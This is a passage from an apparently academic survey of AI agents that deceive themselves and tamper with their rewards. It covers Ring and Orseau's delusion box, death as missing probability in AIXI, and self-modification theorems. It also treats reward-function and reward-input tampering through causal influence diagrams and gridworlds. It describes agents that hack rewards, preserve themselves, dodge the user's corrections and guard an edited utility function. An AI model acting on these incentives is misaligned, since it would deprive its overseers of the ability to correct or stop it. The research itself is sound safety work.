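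A less obvious assumption is that using the box doesn't itself lead to death. Although the program sent to the box is still hidden, the environment can now read the agent's code, and a manager who read it could work out that the robot was going to delude itself. If she replaces any robot that uses the box, a robot that uses it gets a reward of 1 once and 0 from then on, while one that mops gets 6 over ten steps. The robot therefore mops, but it still isn't a survival agent. If it were offered a job that gives a reward of 0.9 per step with a 1 per cent risk of replacement at each step, it would expect about 8.5 over ten steps and take the job, whereas a survival agent would refuse.

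An agent's horizon determines which dangers affect its choices. An agent that counts only its next reward gets 1 from the box whatever else it does, so it has no reason to protect its code. With a fixed horizon of ten steps, a robot gives no weight to a replacement due in fifty. If hiding takes twenty steps, it will be too late to hide once the replacement comes within the horizon. This would look like neglect, although the robot has done the best it can by its own measure. Weights that shrink with each step have a milder effect. With a factor of 0.9 per step, rewards after the fiftieth step carry about half a per cent of the total weight. But a self-deluding agent has so little else to gain that this can be enough to decide what it does.

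### Agents that blind themselves

The reward-seeker might miss a threat if it could not tamper with its reward without also changing the rest of its observation. For example, if a robot's only sensor were the ceiling camera, taping the same photograph over the lens would raise its reward but also stop it from seeing the manager.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents usually have this problem, because they have to replace what the inner environment sends them. Ring and Orseau consider the goal-seeker's behaviour less clear and expect it to depend heavily on the goal. They suggest that it might first reach a safe state in the inner environment, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment, and then use the box there for as long as it needs to. Or it might pursue the goal without the box, unless doing so was dangerous enough to make the box the better choice.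 The robot that needs three photographs of a clean floor would be blind for only three steps, so it could wait until the manager had gone home before using the box.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the goal-seeker also becomes a mere survival agent, but their definition of its utility counts against this. The goal-seeker has a reason to survive until it reaches its goal, which it can do only once. After that, its utility is 0 at every step whether or not its code is intact, so it loses nothing if the manager replaces it.

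For the prediction-seeker, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton, which sets the box to pass on real observations unchanged. While the agent's original code is running, the box can supply endless predictable observations. If the simpleton takes over, the observations come from a complicated world and most predictions fail. The optimal prediction-seeker therefore protects its code much as a survival agent does. But an agent that doesn't already know its environment faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information to stay alive and gathering information means making prediction errors. They think such an agent may find the box quite appealing.

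A self-deluding agent may be able to watch for threats without giving up much reward. Each time it checks its real surroundings, it loses at most one correct prediction. If it would otherwise predict correctly for a thousand steps, it gains by checking whenever this reduces its chance of imminent death by more than about one in a thousand. The best plan might be to check at intervals, but these are hard to choose because an agent that can't see its surroundings doesn't know how quickly threats arrive.

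In Statement 7, Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. They argue for this using a similar agent that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. A simpleton receives a constant, predictable 0, so a surprise implies that the original code is running. But intact code does not imply a surprise, because a working agent's observations can still match its predictions. (The paper prints the two implication arrows the other way round, but its explanation fits only this reading.) The delusion box can't guarantee a surprise, since the agent can predict what it programs the box to return.

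A knowledge-seeking agent still protects its code, because a simpleton chooses its actions badly and learns little. Ring and Orseau describe it as "somewhat more timorous" than it was when nothing could kill it. Unlike a survival agent, however, it would risk its code if it expected to learn enough. Of these agents, only the knowledge-seeking agent has a standing reason to risk its survival, and it is also the only one that mostly refuses the delusion box.

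### The simpleton gambit

The simpleton comes from a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), in which the environment can read the agent's code but only the agent can change it. The paper introduced the "Simpleton Gambit", an offer of very high reward if the agent turns itself into a program that can only repeat a default action.

Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step by mopping and is offered 0.9 per step for as long as it remains a simpleton. Over a thousand steps, mopping yields 600 and accepting yields 900. The planning rule counts the reward that arrives after the change, so a reward-seeking robot accepts, and it cannot reconsider afterwards. If the offer may be false and a cheated simpleton gets nothing, the robot still accepts when it thinks the chance of payment is more than two thirds.

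Even without a delusion box, this agent gives up its ability to act. With a reliable box, it would already expect 1,000, the most any offer could give it, so it would gain nothing by accepting. The box would therefore protect the agent's code against this kind of bribe.

Losing the ability to act is attractive in the gambit because the simpleton is rewarded, but it is the worst possible outcome in Statement 6 because the simpleton gets 0. Ring and Orseau chose that 0 to make their example work, but in AIXI a similar value follows from how the agent assigns probabilities.

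### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that eventually stop producing observations, and nobody can remove them all because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will keep going. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. For example, if it gives a 50 per cent chance to a photograph of a clean floor and 30 per cent to a photograph of a dirty one, and these are the only possible observations, the remaining 20 per cent is unassigned.

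Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. For a hypothesis $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, this is

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha),$$

where $e$ ranges over the possible observations, including the reward. An agent that receives no further observation can take no further action, so its interaction with the world is over. They proved that an agent maximizing its expected reward values this kind of death exactly as it would value a state that it can never leave and that pays 0 at every step. The agent behaves as if death were worth 0, although no part of it stores that number. Ring and Orseau's simpleton is in such a state unless something restores the original code.

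Two further theorems cover an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some available action has a value other than 0, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but it can when death is modeled as missing probability, which has no reward to subtract from. A robot that earns 0.6 per step can expect 6 over ten steps if it lives and 0 if it dies. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, it can expect −4 if it lives but still 0 if it dies, so it prefers to die. If they also added an explicit death state and subtracted 1 from its reward, ten steps of death would be worth −10 and the robot would prefer to live.

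Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device, because the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could become dangerously intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

### The box and the reward range

We can infer from this result and Statement 6 that a self-deluding agent's interest in survival depends on where its designers put zero on the reward scale, though neither paper does so. The table gives the robot's expected total reward over ten steps on two scales.

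| What the robot does | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mops | 6 | −4 |
| Uses a perfect box | 10 | 0 |
| Uses a box that returns the lowest reward 1 per cent of the time | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Dies at once | 0 | 0 |

Death is worth a reward of 0. If rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome and self-delusion the best, so the robot has the strongest possible reason to stay alive. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the best reward the box can return is 0, the same as death, so a robot with a perfect box would be indifferent between living and dying. Martin and colleagues' theorem about suicidal agents does not cover this tie because it requires strictly negative rewards.

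If the box fails 1 per cent of the time, or takes a step to set up, the tie breaks and death becomes strictly better than self-delusion, provided that an equally quick and certain way to die is available. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same faults barely affect the robot's preference for living. Whether a self-deluding agent neglects its survival therefore depends on its reward scale, even if the box and the agent's intelligence stay the same. An agent with negative rewards can prefer death even without a delusion box, since mopping for −4 is already worse than dying.

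### Ignorance instead of death

Missing probability may represent ignorance about what comes next rather than death. A hypothesis that stops producing observations may just be a predictor that has run out of predictions. In their work on utility functions for AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of dying.

One proposal is to treat the agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, each dividing the missing probability among the possible futures differently. The agent then evaluates each plan by the least favourable distribution in the set. If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst future gives 0 reward forever, so each plan's value is the same as under the death interpretation. The proposal therefore doesn't affect the self-preserving agent with rewards from 0 to 1.

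Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, and a pessimistic rule assigns the worst possible future, −1 at every step, to any act that leaves the agent with no predictions. Over ten steps, death is then worth −10 instead of 0, so the agent no longer prefers it to mopping for −4. A perfect delusion box, still worth 0, is the best of the three and no longer ties with death. The self-deluding robot therefore has a reason to avoid whatever its hypotheses cannot predict.

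The choice of interpretation can matter even when all rewards are positive. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, while the risky one ends the interaction half the time and otherwise gives 2. Rewards count for half as much with each step into the future. If the end is interpreted as death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth two thirds. The pessimistic rule instead assumes the lowest possible reward, here 1, for every step after the agent's predictions run out. The risky policy is then worth four thirds, so the agent should take the risk.

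Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and say that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism. They suggest that it might be better to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An agent that did this would have no missing probability to interpret, so it would treat death as bad only if it had some other hypothesis about death, such as that it leads to a state with a reward of 0.

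### Agents that have to learn about danger

Statement 6 and the theorems about seeking or avoiding death concern agents that already know their environment. Martin and colleagues also showed that AIXI, which has to learn, becomes increasingly confident that it is safe, even when it is not. Suppose AIXI starts with equal weight on two hypotheses that predict the same observations, except that one adds a 1 per cent chance of death at every step. Each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99. Only death would be evidence for that hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. After a thousand steps, the odds are about 1 to 23,000, even if the dangerous hypothesis is true.

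This makes it harder to accept Ring and Orseau's expectation that a learning agent will come to behave like one that knows its environment. Martin and colleagues found that the more risk AIXI survives, the further its behaviour diverges from the informed agent's. Their result concerns risks that AIXI runs. If it always keeps away from a cliff, it never gathers evidence that falling is safe, and it may go on believing that the fall would kill it.

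Overconfidence of this kind is unrelated to the delusion box, and it may do more harm to an honest agent. An honest robot that puts the danger at 1 in 23,000 will ignore it for a slightly cleaner floor. A self-deluding robot gains nothing from a cleaner floor, so even a tiny chance of death can make it choose the safer of two acts.

A learning agent may also underestimate the danger of changing its own code. Everitt and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that being able to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the change and judges the future by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means that self-modification does not lower the agent's utility. A reward-seeker may still give up its ability to act in exchange for reward, as in the simpleton gambit. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak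 (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the result does not extend to agents that are not perfectly rational. In a discussion of the online post *failures of an embodied aixi*, one commenter expected that AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, would quickly replace itself with something useless if someone connected its output to its own source code, because it would start without a good model of self-modification. The commenter thought that any agent without detailed knowledge of its environment would have the same problem.

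### Can AIXI represent its own vulnerability?

AIXI can at least represent its observations ending. The manager's simpleton is a different problem, because the robot keeps acting but no longer does what AIXI would choose. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, in AIXI's model, no event in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and has no reason to think that the game is running them.

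A hypothesis in which reward stays at 0 after a certain event, whatever the agent does, would give replacement roughly the right value. But AIXI would have to come to believe this about its own disk before the manager reached it. Ring and Orseau avoid this problem by writing the next program, $c(h')$, into the planning rule, but they leave the computer that runs the program outside the world, where nothing can slow it down or switch it off. Their model therefore falls short of the requirement in *Embedded Agency* that an agent reason about itself as one more physical system made of modifiable parts.

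Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair, a "joint AIXI" that treats its own actions as products of the same kind of program that generates its observations. They proved that it can fail even in an environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct observations falls to zero. The agent might never choose these worst-case sequences, however. If its probabilities are first rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI does learn to predict any deterministic computable environment.

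Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about "reflective AIXI", whose hypotheses include machines as powerful as the agent, so it can include its own behaviour in what it predicts. But it still has unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how such an agent would treat repeated improvements to itself. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) went furthest towards a mortal agent. It defined intelligence for agents that the environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

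## When does an agent gain by changing its reward function?

A cleaning robot with a delusion box changes the observations it receives. If it can get into the office computer, it can also edit the program that turns each photograph into a 1 or a 0, which is reward-function tampering. Everitt and colleagues argued that whether the robot has a reason to do this depends largely on how it evaluates its plans. If it scores every predicted future with its current program, it gains nothing directly by later installing one that outputs 1 more often. They reached this conclusion using causal influence diagrams, which let an analyst rule out many incentives by following arrows.

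### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node, connected by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node, drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes. A utility node, often drawn as a diamond, is a number, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of these numbers. Everything else is a chance node, drawn as a circle. A solid arrow means that one node directly affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it decides.

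In a diagram of one step of the robot's work, the action is the decision node, the reward is the utility node, and the floor, the daylight and the office manager's mood are chance nodes. Arrows run from the action to the floor and from the floor to the reward. An arrow also runs from the daylight to the reward, because shadows can look like dark marks. Mopping is noisy, so another runs from the action to the manager's mood, but no arrow leaves the mood.

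The robot might try to influence anything that lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its utility. The floor is on such a path. The daylight isn't, because the robot can't make the day overcast, even though it would benefit if it were. The manager's mood isn't either, because the robot can change it but gains no reward by doing so.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave this test a formal basis. They define an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable $X$ as a case where, for every optimal policy,

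$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}]\neq\mathbb{E}[U],$$

given what the agent knows when it decides. On the right is the utility the agent expects. On the left is the utility it would expect if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under another decision $d$. Suppose that the optimal robot mops and gets a reward of 1. If the floor were as dirty as it would have been had the robot stood still, and everything else stayed the same, the reward would be 0. The robot therefore has an incentive to control the floor. For diagrams with one decision $D$, they proved that such an incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if the diagram contains a directed path $D\to X\to U$.

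If the diagram has no path, no choice of probabilities and rewards can create the incentive. A path shows only that some choice would create it, and the actual probabilities and rewards may not. Everitt and colleagues therefore state that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. For example, if the office program already returned 1 for every photograph, the robot would gain nothing by editing it, although the path from the robot's action through the program to its reward would still be there. A diagram also cannot show how strong an incentive is. It looks the same whether an edit would raise the average reward from 0.6 to 1 or from 0.99 to 1.

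An agent can affect something it has no incentive to influence, as when the robot annoys the manager without gaining anything from it. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, while an incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable. The same kind of path test applies to both.

When a variable affects an agent's utility only through the agent's own decision, any incentive to change that variable is an incentive for better information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a person's fitness. The system cannot observe how active the person is, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The count affects fitness only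 through the recommendation, so the system would benefit from a more accurate count, perhaps after an update to the tracker's software, but not from one that was simply higher.

### The path through the reward program

To model reward-function tampering, Everitt and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the implemented reward function $\Theta^R_t$ can change from one step to the next. The change may depend on the agent's action, the state and the user's corrections. Two kinds of path then lead from the first action to the next reward:

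$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to R_2.$$

An agent can influence its reward by two paths. The first goes through the state of the world, which is how the designers want the agent to earn its reward. The second goes through the reward function. Because of this second path, a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 1).

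They show that it can be a real goal with a small gridworld, a world of square tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step it receives

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either $+1$ or $-1$ and has its own tile in the grid. When the agent steps on a parameter's tile, that parameter switches sign. Another tile represents the user, who wants diamonds. When the agent steps on it, the diamond parameter becomes $+1$ and the rock parameter $-1$. The initial reward function is wrong because it rewards rocks instead of diamonds.

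The designers hope the agent will visit the user and stay off the parameter tiles. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering if the agent causes either condition to fail, so an agent that walks around the user to avoid a correction is tampering, and so is one that edits the parameters.

Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The standard agent switches the diamond parameter so that both parameters are $+1$, then pushes all three objects into the goal area. From then on it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward function gives $1-2=-1$. An agent that accepted the user's correction and fetched only the diamond would observe a reward of 1, so the standard agent has a reason to tamper.

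### Judging the future by today's function

According to Everitt and colleagues, Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, because his Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its code, including its reward function. His solution was to have the agent predict the states its plans would lead to and score those states with its current reward function. At time $k$, the agent maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization.

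Suppose the cleaning robot follows this rule and considers editing its program to return 1 for every photograph. It predicts the photographs it would receive after the edit and runs the unedited program on them. They show a dirty floor, so the program returns 0 for each one. The robot might prefer to have started with a program that returned 1 more often, but it can't change which program it uses to evaluate this edit.

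For this to work, the agent must be able to run the reward function on states it has only imagined, whereas a standard learner just receives numbers. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this ability "query access" in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They think most algorithms that plan with a model of the world could be converted fairly easily, but those without one may be harder to convert. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) later built a practical version for a common family of learning algorithms.

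In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. In 2016 Everitt and his co-authors formalized this argument to find out where it fails. In their model, every action includes a choice of the agent's next policy or utility function, so self-modification takes no time and can always succeed. They compared three ways an agent might calculate the value of a plan.

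A hedonistic agent judges each future step by whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its present policy would remain in charge. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but recognizes that a modified version of itself will act differently. If $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$ and $\gamma$ is the factor by which utility shrinks per step, the hedonistic agent maximizes the expected value of the first sum, and the ignorant and realistic agents that of the second:

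$$\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k).$$

The ignorant and realistic agents differ only in the actions they expect.

The earlier figures for the robot illustrate the difference. Mopping is worth 6 over ten steps without discounting. Suppose the robot can edit its program instantly, and that the edited robot would stand still and receive full reward whatever it does.

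| Agent | Value of keeping the program and mopping | Value of editing the program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Does not edit |

The theorems generalize these rows. The hedonistic agent can always obtain the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, by installing a utility function that gives 1 to everything. For the ignorant agent, a modification doesn't change the value of a plan, so the agent might install anything and could, for example, damage its own circuitry. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

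That last theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A realistic robot that is about to mop could install a policy that would behave terribly if the robot had left the building instead, because that situation will never arise. The theorem is still stronger than Hibbard's earlier result that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and his co-authors showed that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however ties are broken. The theorem does not rule out the agent using a delusion box to falsify the observations that its utility function takes as input, so it does not conflict with Ring and Orseau's remark about Gödel machines.

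If the designers chose the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected. If the agent is supposed to learn its goals through changes to its utility function, it may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove any part of its program that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

### A trivial goal and the will to survive

The 2016 paper opens with the worry that a highly intelligent agent might change its goal to something trivially achievable and from then on strive only to survive. This bears directly on whether self-deluding agents neglect themselves. The paper describes a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to install a utility function that always returns 1. The agent then "only needs to make sure that no one reverts the utility function". The paper warns that such an agent could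 be hard to stop and compares it to a computer virus, which is very simple and only persists.

The hedonistic theorem proves that installing the trivial utility function, which gives 1 to every history, is optimal, but not that the agent will then struggle to survive. In the formal model, nobody can switch the agent off, and only the agent can change its utility function. After it installs the trivial function, all its actions are worth the same, so it has no reason to prefer protecting itself to doing anything else. The paper acknowledges a more benign outcome, in which the agent does not care whether anyone shuts it down, and leaves open which conditions lead to which outcome.

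Some of those conditions follow from the models in the previous section. A function that gives 1 to every history also gives 1 to histories in which the agent has been switched off, as long as such histories still count. If the robot's world model includes "switched off in a cupboard" as a state like any other, ten steps in the cupboard are worth 10, and the robot has no reason to avoid them. But if being switched off ends the history, as in Martin and colleagues' account of death, the steps that never happen are worth 0, so the robot has a reason to stay on.

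The robot may also resist having its old program restored, depending on how it evaluates the future after the edit. If it is still hedonistic, it expects 10 with the trivial program and 6 with the old one, so it will guard the trivial program. If it now judges the future by its present function, it has no reason to resist, because that function gives 1 to every step whichever program is installed later. An agent could therefore resist being switched off yet accept a repair. A self-deluding agent will defend its delusion, as it is usually pictured doing, only if shutdown would lower the value it expects and it evaluates the future by the functions it will have then.

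*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an agent with a future chance to tamper with its reward already has a strong reason to preserve itself and conceal its plans. This reason comes from hedonistic evaluation, since the argument assumes that the agent maximizes all the reward it will ever receive. The argument also assumes that the agent remains a competent planner. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, caution that it is tricky to model a system that starts out like an agent but becomes less goal-directed through self-modification or accidental damage. An agent that broke its own planning while editing its reward would be such a system.

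### Planning for a change of goals, or ignoring it

An agent that always uses its current reward function can still undo its own work. If the function changes halfway through the task, the agent in the gridworld may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then several more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. This is called time inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take it into account when planning from agents that ignore it.

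The agent that takes it into account is the realistic agent of 2016. Its diagram has a path that the simple description of current-reward-function optimization leaves out:

$$A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3.$$

The final reward is still calculated with the first reward function, but the second reward function determines what the agent does at step two and so affects the state at step three. The agent therefore has a reason to influence its future reward function, which is to make its later actions serve its present function, not to receive higher numbers. According to Claim 2, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal this agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it.

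In the gridworld, the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks and gives 2 per step when two rocks are in the goal area. If the agent visited the user, its future self would fetch the diamond and leave the rocks outside, which is worth $-1$ by the initial function. So the agent avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. It keeps its reward function but earns $-2$ per step by the intended function, which is worse than the standard agent's $-1$.

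The other agent chooses each action as if it would always pursue its current reward function. The idea comes from work by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that do not resist interruption. In this agent's diagram, no path leads from the action through the future reward function to the reward, so by Claim 3 the agent has no instrumental goal to influence that function. This result requires only two of the three assumptions.

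This agent also sets out to gather rocks. But there is a wall next to its starting tile, and the direct route down into the grid crosses the user's tile. The agent has no reason to take a detour, so it crosses the tile, and the user corrects its reward function. From the next step on, it seeks diamonds, and it ends up with a reward of 1 per step under both the observed and the intended reward functions.

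The agent succeeds partly because of where the user stands. It does not avoid the user, but it has no reason to look for the user. If the user's tile were in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks for the whole episode. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental changes, so if a parameter tile lay on its shortest route, it would step on the tile and tamper as a side effect, even without an incentive to tamper.

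The 2016 paper treats this kind of ignorance as a defect, while the 2021 paper presents it as a useful design. They differ because they make different assumptions about the original function. The 2016 paper measures performance by the agent's first utility function, assuming that it captures what the designers wanted. By that measure, any change is at best harmless. In the gridworld, the first function is wrong, so an agent that protects it does badly. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

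A designer may make this choice without noticing. Two standard learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, estimate the value of an action differently. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best one. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may naturally account for changes to their behaviour, and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

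### Three missing arrows

Claims 2 and 3 depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues list these absences as three assumptions and concede that many real situations will not fully satisfy them.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function. Suppose a second robot will share its bucket only with robots whose programs reward cooperation. The cleaning robot could then get a cleaner floor, which its present function rewards, by installing a program that looked cooperative. The diagram would need an arrow from the reward function to the state of the world, and changing the function could be worthwhile even for an agent that ignores how its goals will change.

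The reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world works. Suppose the manager knows whether the back room has a tiled floor or a carpet, but the robot doesn't. The robot might find out by altering its program and watching how she corrects it. An agent that plans for later changes to its reward function can predict that its future self would use this information, so it may tamper to learn. The agent that ignores such changes also assumes that it will never observe its future reward functions, so an informative function causes no problem for it.

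Finally, the function must be *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a future step may depend on the state of the world at that step but not on the reward function installed by then. Suppose the designers gave the robot a point whenever the reward computer's display showed a 1, because they thought of the display as a convenient summary of a clean floor. The robot evaluates the future by this present rule, but the rule depends on the output of whatever program is installed later. If the robot edits that program to return 1, the display will show a 1 and the present rule will award the point. The robot therefore again has an incentive to tamper, even though it follows current-reward-function optimization exactly.

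None of these assumptions makes the current function a good one. The unedited program would still approve of a floor stained brown all over.

### Learning a function that the agent cannot influence

An agent that protects its reward function resists correction, and one that ignores future changes to it has no reason to seek correction. Another approach treats the user's corrections as evidence about a target that the agent cannot change. Armstrong, Orseau and others call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent's actions cannot change which reward function it should expect to end up with. Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to build such a process.

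In direct learning, the agent maximizes the intended reward function $\Theta^R_*$ itself. It never observes this function, but it starts with some beliefs about it and updates them with data from the user by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta_*\mid\text{data})\propto P(\theta_*)\,P(\text{data}\mid\theta_*).$$

The agent's actions may affect the data, but they cannot affect what the user wanted in the first place.

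Training a reward function on human feedback looks similar to direct learning but has a different diagram, as Everitt and colleagues pointed out in their comparison of safety frameworks. The feedback trains a model that produces the reward, so it lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward, and the agent may gain by distorting it. In direct learning, the arrow to the reward comes straight from the user's preferences. The data affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, much as the step count affects fitness only through the recommended calorie intake. Claim 4 therefore says that if the three assumptions hold for the user's data, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for those data is to make them more informative about the intended function.

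This gives the agent in the gridworld a reason to visit the user. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds and not rocks, or rocks and not diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks, any combination it could put in the goal area has an expected reward of 0. If the user's tile always gave the right answer, the agent could expect 1 per step in the first case and 2 in the second, an average of 1.5. If it thought the answer was right 90 per cent of the time, the average would be 1.2. It would gain nothing by switching a parameter itself, because it would learn nothing about the user from doing so.

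The weak point is the term $P(\text{data}\mid\theta_*)$, which describes how the user's behaviour depends on what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended function or the intended rewards, so it cannot learn this relation from experience, and the designers have to specify it. If they wrongly told the agent that the user's answers were no better than a coin toss, it would expect to gain nothing from a visit and would ignore any correction. Everitt and colleagues note that a common choice, assuming that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, does not describe data the agent has tampered with.

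The second method uses a counterfactual reward function. The designers choose a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ that should have little influence on the user. The agent predicts which reward function it would have been given if it had followed that policy, and uses that function to judge the actual state of the world. The diagram has two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The agent's real actions affect only the first copy, and the reward function comes from the second.

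In the gridworld, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have produced a reward function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. Under Claim 5, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for its actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one. An advantage over direct learning is that the agent can learn how users respond by observing them, provided they would respond the same way in the real and counterfactual courses of events.

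This method fails when the user learns something that the safe policy would not have revealed. Suppose the safe policy for the cleaning robot is to stand by the door. The manager watches it mop instead, notices that people slip on the wet tiles, and changes the program so that wet floors count against it. If the robot had stood by the door, nobody would have slipped and she would have changed nothing. The robot correctly concludes that the counterfactual reward function has no penalty for wet floors, so it disregards a correction that she plainly meant.

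Both methods can require a great deal of computation, and both give the agent an incentive to seek information. Designers usually want this, since an agent that is unsure of its task should ask, and it may take more care to keep several options open in the meantime. But the incentive does not limit how the agent learns what the user wants, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. In this respect Claims 4 and 5 are weaker than Claim 3, which leaves the agent with no instrumental goal concerning its reward function.

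They therefore suggest combining the approaches. The agent learns about the intended function by an uninfluenceable process, but plans as if nobody would change that process. It then has a reason to seek the user's corrections but no reason to stop the user from changing how it learns. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the function installed at that moment.

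## Can an agent be designed to refuse the delusion box?

An agent that protects its reward function can still feed that function false information. Suppose the cleaning robot judges every plan by the program now installed on the office computer. The robot considers taping a photograph of a clean floor over the camera lens, predicts the pictures the camera would then take, and runs the unedited program on them. The program finds no dark marks and returns 1 every time. The plan leaves the program unchanged, so the methods for preventing reward-function tampering don't help.

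### From the action to the camera

In the diagram that Everitt and colleagues draw for reward-input tampering, the reward depends on the observation $O_t$, which depends in turn on the state $S_t$ and the parameter $\Theta^O_t$. Two paths then lead from the first action to the next reward:

$$A_1\to S_2\to O_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2.$$

The first path goes through the floor and the second through the camera. The second path may give a standard reinforcement-learning agent an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function's inputs (Claim 6).

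The parameter $\Theta^O_t$ has to describe how the observation depends on the features that matter to the task, not on the whole state of the room. Taping a photograph over a camera changes how its image depends on the floor, but the camera still records whatever is in front of the lens, so its image depends on the state of the room as a whole in the same way as before.

The robot can judge the future by today's reward function because that function takes a string of bits as input, and the robot can run it on any picture it imagines. Judging the future through today's camera is more difficult. The camera's observation function takes a state of the world as input, which makes it much harder to query.

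Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a second gridworld, which contains a diamond, a rock and a goal area. The agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears somewhere in its view. Another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

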